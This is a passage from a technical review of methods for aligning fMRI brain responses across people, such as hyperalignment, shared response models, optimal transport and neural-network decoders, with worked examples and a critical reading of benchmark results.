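Another weakness is that each imagery block began four seconds after the person had watched and imagined the same action, so part of the signal may be left over from watching. But the finger-press study by Kilmarx and colleagues also found a gain outside visual cortex. Its gap between anatomical alignment and hyperalignment was even larger, and did not depend on imagined movements.

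Al-Wasity and colleagues suggest that the order may have mattered so much here because motor cortex varies more between people, or because 25 similar arm movements evoke a narrower range of responses than a feature film. The second explanation fits the algebra, because stimuli that excite few directions leave much of each rotation to be determined by noise and the starting point.

### Making the rotation unique

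The order of participants matters less in visual areas. Andreella and colleagues shuffled the order of 31 viewers of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* 100 times and hyperaligned three visual regions each time. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders was only about one percentage point. But each order produces a different shared space, and so a different brain map of the decoder's weights, which makes it hard to tell which voxels the decoder uses.

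Their remedy, a model called ProMises, adds information about where the voxels are. Let G be the group average that a person's data X should match. Ordinary Procrustes takes the singular value decomposition of XᵀG. ProMises takes it of

XᵀG + kF, where the entry of F for two voxels is exp(−distance between them)

F is 1 on the diagonal and falls towards 0 for voxels that are far apart, so the fit favours rotations that mix neighbouring voxels. The number k sets the strength of this preference, and the researchers choose it by cross-validation. The term kF comes from a prior distribution over rotations. Because F has no zero singular values, the sum normally has none either, and the solution is unique.

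The unique solution that ProMises finds can still be wrong. In the earlier case where faces and houses were the only stimuli, if the two voxels are one unit apart, F has the rows (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1). With a small k, ProMises gives the matrix that swaps the two voxels, because the correct rotation needs a negative weight and F favors positive ones. With k = 1, it gives a 45° rotation, halfway between the correct rotation and no rotation. The prior resolves the ambiguity by an assumption about brains, so more varied stimuli are still needed to resolve it with evidence.

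The assumption seems reasonable in practice. In the film data, ProMises roughly doubled the accuracy of anatomical alignment. It also generally beat ordinary hyperalignment, although ordinary hyperalignment with the most favorable participant orders did better in two of the three regions. In a separate whole-brain analysis of six people viewing eight kinds of picture, accuracy was 60% with ProMises and 40% with anatomical alignment.

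### Covering the whole cortex

A single rotation for the whole cortex could mix a voxel in visual cortex with one in the frontal lobe. ProMises discourages this through F, while an older method, searchlight hyperalignment, prevents it. In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018) first aligned everyone's cortical surface anatomically. They then ran hyperalignment separately in a disc with a radius of 20 mm around each of the 40,962 points on each hemisphere's surface. The discs overlap heavily, so each point belongs to many of them. The researchers added the discs' matrices together into one large matrix per hemisphere, in which two points have a non-zero weight only if they share a disc.

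The summed matrix is no longer a rotation, so it preserves distances only approximately. Andreella and colleagues count this as a defect. But the procedure can also move information into a region from neighboring cortex, which helps because an atlas region doesn't cover quite the same functions in every person. In the 2020 review by Haxby and colleagues, the distances between responses to different film moments correlated at 0.21 between people after anatomical alignment and at 0.32 after searchlight hyperalignment. Rotating a fixed set of voxels could not have changed this correlation.

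Van Uden and colleagues tested the method on 18 people who watched an hour of a nature documentary. They trained models to predict the response at each point of the cortex from a description of the animals, actions and scenery on screen, then tested them on a part of the film they had not used for alignment or training. After hyperalignment, models trained on 17 other people generally predicted a person's responses better than models trained on that person's own data. With anatomical alignment alone, the models trained on other people lost much of the fine spatial detail.

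### Alignment by connectivity

All of these fits require everyone to see the same stimuli at the same time. *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* (Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby, 2018) removed this requirement by changing what the rows of the matrix represent. Each row is now a target region elsewhere in the brain, and each entry is the correlation over time between one voxel's activity and that target's. In *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, for example, each of 59,412 points on the cortex had 360 such correlations, one for each region of an atlas. The Procrustes step is unchanged.

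This works because everyone has the same target regions, whatever they are watching. It relies on anatomical alignment to match those regions across people, but this requires much less precision than matching single voxels, for the same reason that coarse patterns survive anatomical alignment and fine ones don't.

Guntupalli and colleagues compared both kinds of hyperalignment on 11 people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, using 15-second film segments. Averaged over 24 brain regions, decoding accuracy was 1.0% with anatomical alignment, 10.4% with connectivity hyperalignment, and 13.7% with response hyperalignment, the version fitted on film moments. These figures are much lower than the 70.6% in ventral temporal cortex because each decoder used only a small patch of the brain, and many patches lay outside visual cortex.

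The ranking reversed for similarity of connectivity. The similarity between a voxel's list of correlations and other people's average list was 0.15 after anatomical alignment, 0.58 after response hyperalignment and 0.67 after connectivity hyperalignment. So each method does best on the kind of data it was fitted to, but most of the gain carries over to the other kind. Some of the increase might only reflect noise reduction, since the fitted weights also reduce the influence of noisy voxels. When the researchers applied the same noise filtering to anatomically aligned data, the similarity was only 0.22.

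The researchers also fitted the method on 20 people lying at rest, with less than 15 minutes of data each. In a second resting session, the similarity between people's connectivity rose from 0.35, with a surface alignment that already uses some functional data, to 0.66. The gain was modest for maps of activity during simple tasks, from 0.58 to 0.65, because such maps are mostly coarse and there was less misalignment to fix. Haxby and colleagues accept that it is not yet known how well a space fitted at rest works for a wide variety of stimuli and tasks.

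Researchers who have a shared film can use both kinds of data. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* fitted a hybrid of the two methods on the second half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and applied it to responses to other stimuli.

### Do brains share information or areas?

Haxby and colleagues argue from these results that if people share the information but not the layout, then the information is the fundamental property and the tuning of any single voxel is secondary. They compare this to language, where different sentences can express the same meaning.

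This goes against a long tradition of explaining ventral temporal cortex by areas with fixed preferences, such as the face area. In support, the review notes that the contrast between faces and objects accounts for only 7% of the variance in responses to the film, while the strongest single dimension accounts for 22%. But a contrast's share of the variance depends on what people look at. The closely related contrast between primates and insects accounts for 6% during the film and over 50% for still pictures of animals and objects. A distinction may also matter to the brain even if it accounts for little of the variance.

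Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, question the premise that tuning is arbitrary. They note that many popular methods analyse the geometry of a population's responses and disregard the tuning of individual neurons. If tuning were arbitrary, one would not expect to keep finding cells that respond selectively to faces, places or food. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* adds that artificial networks also contain units selective for particular categories, although these networks have no information about the categories' importance to people. It proposes that this happens because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so a rotated version of the same code would not work equally well in the network.

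The success of hyperalignment can't settle this dispute. Suppose two brains contained the same voxels with the same preferences, only in different places. The matrix that matches them up is orthogonal, so the Procrustes fit would find it, and decoders would transfer just as well as they do now. High accuracy after a rotation is therefore compatible with both fixed tuning in shuffled positions and tuning that is free to vary. A better test would compare how accurately a full rotation and a one-to-one matching of voxels or neurons align new data. Even then, each fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, so a result for voxels might not hold for the cells inside them.

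## Shared response models, optimal transport and how the methods compare

Hyperalignment gives the shared space as many dimensions as there are voxels, although 35 dimensions worked equally well in the *Raiders of the Lost Ark* study. *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2015) fits a small number of dimensions from the start. The model assumes that a film drives a few time courses common to all viewers, and that each brain has its own voxel pattern for each time course.

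### A few time courses that everyone shares

The model is

X_i ≈ W_i S

X_i holds person i's responses, with one row per voxel and one column per film moment (hyperalignment had rows and columns the other way round). S has k rows, each a time course shared by everyone. W_i is specific to person i and has one row per voxel and k columns. Each column shows how strongly one shared time course appears in each voxel. The columns of W_i are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles.

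Suppose k is 1 and two viewers have three voxels each. The first viewer's map is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the second's is (0, 0.6, −0.8). When the shared time course has the value 2, the model predicts the response (1.2, 1.6, 0) in the first viewer and (0, 1.2, −1.6) in the second. Multiplying each voxel's response by its map entry and summing the products recovers the shared value of 2 for both viewers, so a decoder that takes the shared value as input works on either.

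The fit minimises the sum of ‖X_i − W_i S‖² over all people:

1. Start with a random W_i with orthonormal columns for each person.
2. Set S to the average of W_iᵀX_i over people.
3. For each person, take the singular value decomposition of X_i Sᵀ, which gives UΣVᵀ, and set W_i = UVᵀ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Step 3 is the Procrustes solution again, with a tall matrix instead of a square one. If k equals the number of voxels, this procedure amounts to hyperalignment.

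Hyperalignment minimises ‖W_iᵀX_i − S‖², the error in the shared space, rather than ‖X_i − W_i S‖², the error in the voxels. The two are equivalent when W_i is a full rotation but not when k is small. Expanding both squares shows that they differ in one term, which is ‖X_i‖² in the voxel version and ‖W_iᵀX_i‖² in the shared-space version. The data fix ‖X_i‖², but ‖W_iᵀX_i‖² shrinks if W_i picks out directions in which the person's voxels hardly respond, so the shared-space fit can reach a low error while matching very little of people's responses. Chen and colleagues tried both versions on the *Raiders* data. As the training error fell, accuracy on new pictures rose with the voxel version but often fell with the shared-space version.

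### The probabilistic version

A typical dataset has thousands of film moments but only a few dozen people. Each W_i therefore rests on plenty of data, while each column of S is an average over a few dozen noisy responses. Chen and colleagues steadied these estimates with a probabilistic model, in which the response of person i at moment t is

x_it = W_i s_t + μ_i + noise

Here μ_i is the person's average response, ρ_i² is the variance of that person's noise, and s_t comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. The researchers fit the model by expectation maximisation, alternating between estimating s_t from the current maps and updating the maps from those estimates.

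The effect on s_t is easiest to see for a single shared time course with variance σ². Let ρ₀ be the sum of 1/ρ_i² over people. The estimate is then a weighted average of everyone's projected responses, in which noisier people count for less, multiplied by

ρ₀σ² / (1 + ρ₀σ²)

If ten people each have a noise variance of 4, ρ₀ is 2.5. A time course with a variance of 1 then keeps 71% of its size, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 20%. The model therefore shrinks weak shared signals much more than strong ones.

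The original algorithm was slow because it inverted a matrix with one row for every voxel of every person, or 500,000 rows for ten people with 50,000 voxels each. Anderson, Capotă and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Factor Analysis on Thousand-Subject Neuroimaging Datasets*, rearranged the equations so that the matrices to invert have only k rows. Richard, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Fast shared response model for fMRI data*, saved more time and memory by averaging voxels within the regions of an atlas, finding S from the averages, and then recovering each person's full map in a single step. On recordings of 19 people listening to *Forrest Gump*, this cut the fitting time from about 20 minutes to 3 and the memory from about 80 gigabytes to between 1 and 3. The faster method predicted left-out brain responses equally well.

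### Adding a person and choosing k

Adding a new person only requires computing that person's map W from the singular value decomposition of X Sᵀ, with S held fixed. Other people's maps stay the same, and a decoder already trained in the shared space needs no retraining. But the new person still has to watch the same varied film.

You can't transfer a decoder directly between two groups if the model was fit to each group separately. If S and the maps W_i fit the data, then so do QS and W_iQᵀ for any k × k rotation Q, so the axes of the two groups' shared spaces may differ. If both groups saw the same film, a Procrustes fit between their two versions of S aligns the spaces, just as it can align two brains.

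Theory does not fix k, the number of shared dimensions, so researchers usually choose it by accuracy on held-out data. A small k drops shared detail, and a large one lets noise back in. Anderson and colleagues put the best values in the tens to hundreds. *Mapping Between fMRI Responses to Movies and their Natural Language Annotations* (2016) used 20 because 20 dimensions captured 90% of the variance in the recordings. That rule doesn't separate shared variance from unshared variance. *Endogenous variation in ventromedial prefrontal cortex state dynamics during naturalistic viewing* used an arbitrary 1,000 per region. In *A Searchlight Factor Model Approach for Locating Shared Information in Multi-Subject fMRI* (2016), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried six values from 10 to 125 in every cube of 125 voxels. They reported the best accuracy for each cube, so those accuracies are somewhat too high.

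### How well the shared responses transfer

Chen and colleagues first measured how similarly two groups of people responded to an episode of *Sherlock*. They analysed 813 voxels in the posterior medial cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. They split 16 viewers into two groups at random, averaged the responses in each, and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.26 with anatomical alignment alone. Blurring the images raised it, as expected if the mismatch is mostly in the fine detail. A shared response model with all 813 dimensions did as well as a 6 mm blur, and one with 50 dimensions gave a correlation 33% higher than that. Better alignment doesn't explain all of this last gain, because cutting 813 dimensions to 50 also removes noise.

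Decoding is a more direct test. The researchers left one person out, fitted the model to the others on half of a film, and used the same half to add the left-out person to the model. They then tried to locate 18-second segments from the other half by matching that person's responses with the group's. On three datasets, the model beat anatomical alignment, hyperalignment and two standard dimensionality-reduction methods. The non-probabilistic version of the model came second.

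They also fitted the maps on *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and decoded which of seven picture categories a left-out person was viewing. A decoder trained on other people was slightly more accurate than one trained on the person's own data. As with hyperalignment, the decoder trained on other people had the advantage of more training data.

### What the model leaves out

In the three-voxel example, suppose the first viewer responds with (2, 1, 0) instead of (1.2, 1.6, 0). The shared value is still 2, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The difference between the two responses, (0.8, −0.6, 0), is at right angles to the map, so the mapping removes it. This helps the decoder if the difference was scanner noise, but it also means the decoder can't detect the difference if it reflected something only this viewer felt or noticed.

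Chen and colleagues showed that the leftover contains real signal. Forty people listened to a 15-minute story that had two possible interpretations. Beforehand, the researchers had given each half of the group a context that favoured a different interpretation. They then trained a classifier to predict which of the two contexts a left-out listener had received, so chance accuracy was 50%. The classifier used activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is most active when people aren't attending to an outside task.

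| Responses used to train the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full response | 72% |
| Only the part common to all listeners | 54% |
| Everything except that part | 70% |
| Only the part common to each group, with the part common to all still in it | 72% |
| Only the part common to each group, after removing the part common to all | 82% |

The part common to all listeners was nearly useless for this task, as expected, since the groups differ in what they don't share. A decoder of interpretation that worked only in the shared space would have failed, even though the recordings contained the information. Removing the part specific to single listeners also helped, but only when the common part was removed too. The researchers tuned the number of dimensions at both stages, so 82% may be a little too high.

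The maps also contain individual signal. Richard and colleagues fitted the model to 647 people aged 18 to 88 who watched eight minutes of a Hitchcock film, then predicted each person's age from W_i alone with an average error of 7.5 years. If the ages were spread evenly, always guessing the middle would give an average error of 17.5 years. The map that contributed most to the prediction covered the dorsal visual pathway, where the response to the film was weaker in older people. A decoder that receives only the shared time courses has no access to these differences.

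The discarded part could be what a decoder needs to detect a concealed intention. If the film never evokes that state, or evokes it at different moments in different viewers, nothing in the fit favors keeping the directions that encode it. A full rotation keeps every direction, but it poorly aligns those the film doesn't excite.

### Maps with more freedom than a rotation

A rotation must treat all directions alike, which is a disadvantage when some voxels are much noisier than others. In the two-voxel example, person A's decoder uses only the first voxel and is right 97.7% of the time. In a new person E, faces evoke (1, 1) and houses evoke (−1, −1). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first voxel and 2 in the second. The rotation that aligns E with A turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), but it also mixes the noise of both voxels into the coordinate that A's decoder uses, so accuracy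 is 83%. A map that gives the first voxel 16 times the weight of the second reaches 98%, the best any linear decoder could do on E.

Ridge regression can find such a map. It allows any matrix M and minimises

‖X_E M − X_A‖² + α‖M‖²

where the rows are film moments again, as in hyperalignment. Each of A's voxels gets its own regression on all of E's voxels, so M can stretch some directions, shrink others and ignore a bad voxel altogether. The penalty α limits overfitting by pulling all weights towards zero. As a result, the predicted responses tend to be too small, which can upset a decoder with a fixed threshold.

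Ferrante, Boccato and colleagues (2024), in *Through their eyes*, compared ridge regression, a Procrustes map and anatomical alignment. They trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from one person's brain activity, using 8,859 images, then aligned three other people to that person with up to 952 images that all four had seen. Anatomical alignment was barely above chance. Ridge regression did best and, with all 952 images, came close to a decoder used on the person it was trained on.

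The comparison favours ridge regression, however, because the researchers computed the scores on the same 952 images they had used to fit the alignment maps, and more flexible maps gain more from this. The decoder itself had not been trained on these images. In a second test, which looks cleaner, the researchers aligned three people from another dataset, scanned at lower field strength, and applied the same decoder. It picked the right image from a pair 73% to 74% of the time, against 69% to 73% for decoders trained on these people's own data. It was worse at the harder task of naming an image's content on the first try, with 9% to 12% correct against 12% to 15%.

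Ferrante and colleagues suggest that brain activity might be the sum of a common concept and an individual perception, and that alignment keeps the concept and treats the individual perception as noise. This would explain why reconstructions from different people looked so alike, and why aligned data sometimes decoded better than the original person's own data.

Canonical correlation analysis has still more freedom, because it transforms both brains. It looks for a weighted sum of voxels in each brain such that the two sums correlate as highly as possible over the film, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The size of a signal doesn't matter, only the correlation, so a faint pattern counts as much as a strong one. With 500 voxels and 400 film moments it can find a pair of sums that correlate perfectly even if both recordings are pure noise. The regularised version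 limits this by mixing two constraints on the weights W:

Wᵀ((1 − λ)XᵀX + λI)W = I

This is ordinary canonical correlation at λ = 0. At λ = 1 the columns of W are orthonormal, which gives the rotation again. Intermediate values of λ weight strong signals more heavily than weak ones without forcing the map to preserve distances.

In the experience of Haxby and colleagues, plain canonical correlation did worse than a rotation, but this ranking isn't universal. *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment* (2025) trained decoders to tell function words such as "the" from content words. Accuracy was 63.8% with a form of canonical correlation that aligns many people at once, 61.1% with hyperalignment and 50.8% with anatomical alignment (chance was 50%). The first two figures come from different validation procedures, so the gap between them means little.

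### Matching voxels with optimal transport

Optimal transport starts by matching voxels to voxels. The cost C_ij of matching voxel i in one brain with voxel j in another is the squared difference between their responses to the same stimuli. The method looks for a table of non-negative numbers P_ij, saying how much of voxel i goes to voxel j, that minimises the total cost

Σ P_ij C_ij

Every voxel must send out and receive the same total amount. Under this rule alone, the optimal solution is a one-to-one matching. In practice, researchers add an entropy term, weighted by ε, which matches each voxel to several others. This makes the result less sensitive to noise and allows the use of the fast Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of a matrix in turn until their totals are right.

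The predicted response of a voxel is then a weighted average of the other brain's voxels, with weights that are never negative. This rules out some correct maps. For example, if person B's patterns are A's rotated by 180°, every response has the opposite sign. A rotation restores A's decoder completely, but a non-negative average cannot reverse the signs, so the decoder performs at chance even after the best matching. The restriction also protects against overfitting, because a rotation or a ridge map can combine large positive and negative weights whose contributions cancel on the training film but not on new data.

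The averaging also blurs the maps, and blurred maps correlate better between people whether or not the matching is right. Correlation between people is therefore a biased way to compare these methods, and decoding accuracy is fairer.

### The benchmark results

*An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding* (Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues, 2021) compared five methods by between-subject decoding accuracy on four public datasets. Two were Procrustes maps, one fitted in separate parcels of cortex and the other in overlapping searchlights. The others were optimal transport in parcels, the shared response model, and intra-subject alignment, which learns how one person's responses to one set of stimuli predict their responses to a second set, then applies that relation to another person.

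Functional alignment generally raised accuracy. The shared response model did best within a single region, and optimal transport within parcels did best across the whole brain. One plausible reason is that a few dozen time courses can summarise a region but not an entire cortex. The researchers also timed the methods, because a map that is quick to fit for one region can be slow to fit for the whole brain.

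A later comparison had the same result for the whole brain. Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2025), in *Functional Templates in fMRI*, tested Procrustes maps and optimal transport on 13 people and six tasks, with the cortex divided into 400 parcels. They aligned people either in pairs or to a template, a group average that they refined in rounds. Optimal transport was more accurate than Procrustes on every task. With a template, it was the most accurate method on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a Mario video game, plain anatomical alignment was the most accurate.

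Optimal transport's lead over rotation bears on the dispute about tuning, because optimal transport comes closer to matching voxels one to one. This lead would be expected if voxels had fixed preferences and only their positions differed between people. But the result is only weak evidence, because a rotation's extra freedom also hurts whenever paired data are scarce, however voxels are tuned.

The advantage of templates should be discounted somewhat, because Jeganathan and colleagues found that accuracy drops when the people being aligned to a template are not the people it was made from. Someone whose own data are in the template correlates with it voxel by voxel, which biases their map towards leaving every voxel where it is. This is equivalent to mixing in some anatomical alignment, and such a mixture happens to work well. When the researchers applied the maps to small artificial spots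 of activity, 69% of the signal, by their measure, stayed within the original spots if the person was in the template, compared with 12% if the template was made from other people. The bias is largest in small groups, and it may have affected Barbarant and colleagues' results, because they aligned everyone to the template before setting aside a test person.

The anatomical baseline matters too. Jeganathan and colleagues replaced a registration based on folds with one that also uses myelin and resting activity. The new registration alone did as well as their blend of anatomical and functional alignment, and adding the blend to it gave a modest further improvement. A large gain over a crude atlas may therefore shrink against a better one.

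### Adding the shape of the cortex

Parcels prevent matches between distant areas, but they also block correct matches when a parcel border falls in the wrong place for a given person. Thual, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning individual brains with Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein*, replaced parcels with a penalty for matching points that are close together in one brain to points that are far apart in the other. Their method, FUGW, also relaxes the requirement of equal totals, so an area that is larger in one person, or missing in another, doesn't need a full match.

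The researchers fitted the matching for pairs of people on 326 activity maps from a wide range of tasks. On 30 maps from other tasks, the correlation between people rose from 0.258 to 0.356. Blurring probably accounts for part of the gain, but alignment also improves decoders. *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023) fitted alignments on images that several people had seen. Decoders then worked significantly better on left-out people than after anatomical alignment alone.

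FUGW is slow because its penalty compares every pair of points in one brain with every pair in the other. Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026), in *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, replaced this with something simpler in a method called SpectralOT, published in July 2026. A cortical surface has natural patterns of vibration, like a drum skin. The three slowest vary smoothly from front to back, top to bottom and side to side, so their values at a point serve as its coordinates. These coordinates follow the shape of the surface, which lets the method match brains whose surfaces have different numbers of points. The cost of matching two points is then

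C = (1 − α)C_func + αC_geom

where C_func compares their responses and C_geom their coordinates. One run of the Sinkhorn algorithm finishes the job. With α = 0 only function counts, and with α = 1 only anatomy.

In the first decoding test, three people had viewed photographs from 27 object categories. A decoder trained on one person's data was tested on another's after alignment. Averaged over the six ordered pairs, accuracy was 14.0% with SpectralOT, 12.1% with anatomical alignment, 10.8% with FUGW and 7.5% with ProMises, the Procrustes method with a spatial prior. SpectralOT beat anatomical alignment in five of the six pairs. Three people are too few to rank methods, and the researchers set α to 0.5 for all of them, although their results on task maps show that FUGW works best at higher values. In a second test, on 13 people reading language stimuli, SpectralOT and FUGW both beat anatomical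 alignment and did not differ significantly.

Barbarant and colleagues attribute the poor result for ProMises, which contrasts with its earlier successes, to the amount of paired data. The fast version of ProMises can only transfer patterns that are combinations of the training patterns. In one of their tests it had 40 activity maps to align about 10,000 points per hemisphere, so it lost nearly everything in a new response that those maps didn't cover. Jeganathan and colleagues fitted ProMises in small parcels to responses to an hour of film, where it did as well as their own blend. Methods that match points directly aren't limited to combinations of the training patterns, and both optimal transport methods improved on anatomical alignment when fitted on a few dozen maps.

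SpectralOT's clearest advantage is speed. Aligning one pair of brains took 34 seconds, compared with 1,023 for FUGW on the same hardware. Aligning 13 people to one another in both directions takes 156 fits, or about an hour and a half with SpectralOT and 44 hours with FUGW. Trying five values of α with FUGW would take more than nine days, so researchers often have to fix α in advance.

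## Adapting a decoder to a new person with little or no shared data

Most of the alignment methods so far need paired responses, and collecting these is the practical bottleneck. Every new person has to lie in the scanner and go through the same film or photographs as the earlier participants. Recordings that other laboratories have already made with different material don't help. (Connectivity hyperalignment is an exception, since it also works on people at rest.)

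In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI recordings, eight people each spent 30 to 40 hours in a scanner looking at up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each. Only about 1,000 of the photographs were shown to all eight. A Procrustes map or a shared response model can learn only from those, so it cannot use about nine-tenths of the recordings for alignment. All the picture-decoding studies in this section use this dataset and try to work without the shared photographs.

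### One input layer per person

Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024), in *MindEye2*, let people see different photographs and connected them through a common neural network. Each person i has a private input layer, a matrix W_i that turns their voxel responses x_i into a list of 4,096 numbers:

h_i = W_i x_i

This layer has to be specific to each person because brains differ in layout and number of voxels (13,000 to 18,000 here). Everything after it is shared. A network uses h_i to predict how CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, represents the photograph the person was viewing. An image generator then turns the prediction into a picture.

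The researchers trained all the layers together, with equal numbers of scans from each person. No step explicitly aligns the brains, but the common network can give the right output for everyone only if each W_i sends the brain responses for similar photographs to similar places, whoever saw them. In the two-voxel example, suppose A and B look at different faces and houses, and B's patterns are rotated by 90°. For a network trained on A to classify B's patterns correctly, B's layer has to send (0, 1) to the face side and (0, −1) to the house side. With only two labels, many layers would do this, because labels constrain the map only in directions that affect the output. Predicting CLIP's representation of a photograph, which has more than 400,000 numbers, constrains the map much more.

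To add a new person, the researchers trained the network on seven people and then continued training on the eighth person's first one-hour session, which had 750 picture presentations. The new input layer alone has 53 to 74 million weights, too many for 750 scans to determine, so a ridge penalty resolves the ambiguity by favouring small weights. As a result, the layer ignores any part of a response that isn't a combination of the 750 training responses, including signals that the first session never evoked.

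These are the averages for the four people who completed all 40 sessions:

| Test | Chance | 1 hour | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the photograph from the scan, among 300 | 0.3% | 57.4% | 98.3% |
| Find the scan from the photograph, among 300 | 0.3% | 79.0% | 98.8% |
| Match the reconstruction to the right photograph, against one alternative | 50% | 79.2% | 93.0% |

Scotti and colleagues describe the one-hour reconstructions as similar in quality to those of a single-subject model trained on 40 times as much data, which is true only of older models. On the reconstruction test, a 2023 decoder by Takagi and Nishimoto scored 82.1% with all 40 hours, close to MindEye2's one-hour score. MindEye2 gained 14 points from the other 39 hours. The one-hour figures may also be slightly too high, because the researchers normalised each voxel using all 40 sessions.

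Accuracy with little data depends heavily on the new person. With one hour of data, the four people scored 78%, 67%, 47% and 38% at finding the photograph, although all exceeded 96% with 40 hours. The number of people used for pretraining hardly mattered. One participant's score was 77.6% when the network was pretrained on seven other people, 80.8% with three, and 80.3% with one. The common network seems to learn mostly how visual responses relate to pictures, and extensive scans of one person provide enough data for that.

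### What the successors add

Two methods from 2026 keep MindEye2's design and its limit of one hour of data from the new person, but change how training continues on that person. In one of them, *Duala*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) noticed that the network separated picture categories clearly for the earlier people but blurred them for the new one. They added one penalty that keeps responses to the same category, such as two different dogs, closer together than responses to different categories, and another that keeps the similarities between categories as they were in the earlier people. Duala therefore needs a category label for each photograph and statistics from the earlier people's recordings.

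*StableMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the earlier people's recordings are unavailable, for example for privacy reasons, and that only the trained network remains. It passes the new person's voxels through both a new input layer and the earlier people's input layers, then mixes the average output of the old layers into the output of the new one. The old layers can't really decode the new responses, because voxels don't correspond across brains, so they serve only as a weak constraint against overfitting. The method also blurs some of the training photographs, because an hour of scans doesn't reliably support the finest details.

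Both methods retrieve the right item about 84% of the time in one direction and 81–82% in the other, but it is uncertain which direction is which. Earlier versions of the MindEye2 paper swapped the labels of the two retrieval scores. Scotti and colleagues corrected them after Shakib Hosseinzadeh reported the error, but Li and colleagues still list MindEye2's scores under the swapped labels, so the successors' labels may be swapped too. The average of the two directions, which doesn't depend on the labels, is 68.2% for MindEye2 and 82.8% for both successors. Reconstruction improved less. Duala scored 83.5% on the reconstruction test, the same as an earlier successor, MindTuner, and almost ten points below MindEye2 with 40 hours of data.

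### An image network as the common reference

*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues, 2026) uses private layers to build a general shared space, like that of the shared response model. Its network, MED-VAE, has a private encoder for each person, which compresses the person's responses into 32 numbers. From these numbers, a private decoder is trained to recover the person's voxel responses, and a common decoder is trained to recover the activations that ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, produces for the same photograph. Because everyone shares the common decoder, it forces their spaces to align. ResNet-50 is no longer needed after training.

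The researchers tested the space on 128 photographs left out of training. For each photograph, they took one person's 32 numbers and found the nearest response in another person's data. The two responses were to the same photograph 46.2% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the shared response model and 18.4% for a Procrustes map (chance was 0.8%). The difference reflects the amount of data as well as the method, because the two older methods could learn only from 872 shared photographs, while MED-VAE learned from the thousands that each person saw alone. The image network also matters. In control tests, accuracy fell to 6.6% with an untrained ResNet-50 and to 1.0% when the researchers shuffled which activations went with which photograph.

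To add a person, Papathanasiou and colleagues froze the common parts and trained a new private encoder and decoder on that person's own photographs. They did this with each of the eight people in turn and recovered about 98% of the alignment quality of joint training. For one person, they also tried a tenth of the data, which is still about four hours of scanning. That person's 32 numbers then correlated with other people's at 0.655, compared with 0.679 for the full data. The reconstruction score for the person's own voxels fell more, from nearly 100% to 64% of the best score that the measurement noise allows.

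The choice of image network also limits the shared space. The researchers acknowledge that the space can align only the aspects of brain activity that the network reflects.

### Matching without shared stimuli

All of these methods need to know which picture the new person was looking at. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, did without this information. A rotation preserves distances, so if two brains arrange photographs in the same geometry, the arrangement alone may reveal how to rotate one onto the other. Researchers had already used this idea to translate between AI embedding models. For two people A and B, the procedure is:

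1. Learn an embedding for each person from repeated presentations. Give more weight to voxels that respond consistently when the same photograph returns. Then train a small network to place responses to the same photograph close together and responses to different photographs far apart. Each response becomes a list of 128 numbers.
2. Average the repetitions, group each person's embeddings into clusters, and find the centre of each cluster.
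3. Compute how similar each centre is to the other centres in the same person. Look for the pairing of A's centres with B's that makes the two sets of similarities agree.
4. Describe every photograph by its similarities to the matched centres. For each of A's photographs, find the photographs of B's with the closest descriptions and average their embeddings. This gives an approximate partner for each of A's responses.
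5. Fit a Procrustes map to these approximate pairs.
6. Rotate A's embeddings with the map, find their nearest neighbours among B's, fit the map again, and move part of the way towards the new solution. Repeat this many times.

The third step, matching A's clusters to B's, is the most important. Suppose A has three clusters, with a similarity of 0.8 between clusters 1 and 2, 0.3 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 2 and 3. B's clusters are x, y and z, with similarities of 0.1 between x and y, 0.8 between x and z, and 0.3 between y and z. The similarities agree only if 1 goes with z, 2 with x and 3 with y. No photograph has to appear in both sets. If A's similarities were all equal, and B's were too, every pairing would fit equally well, so the method needs an irregular pattern of similarities.

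Forty clusters can be paired in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, too many to try them all, so a search can return a wrong pairing, and its result depends on the random starting point. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues therefore computed ten candidate rotations for each ordered pair of people and chose among them by consistency. Rotating from one person to a second and then to a third should give about the same result as rotating from the first to the third directly. This check uses no shared photographs, but it needs at least three people, so it can't help match a new person to a single earlier one. In 100 runs of the selection, 63 produced the same set of rotations, and the others performed almost identically.

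### How well unpaired matching works

The researchers tested the rotations on 515 shared photographs that they had left out of the fitting. They rotated one person's response to a photograph into another person's space and checked whether the nearest response there was to the same photograph, which would happen by chance 0.2% of the time.

| Method of connecting two brains | Correct photograph ranked first |
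|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.7% |
| Mapping each brain onto an image or language model | 35–48% |
| Unpaired matching, one pair of people at a time | 78.0% |
| Unpaired matching, made consistent across all eight people | 82% |
| Procrustes map fitted on paired responses | 88.2% |
| Ridge regression fitted on paired responses | 88.6% |

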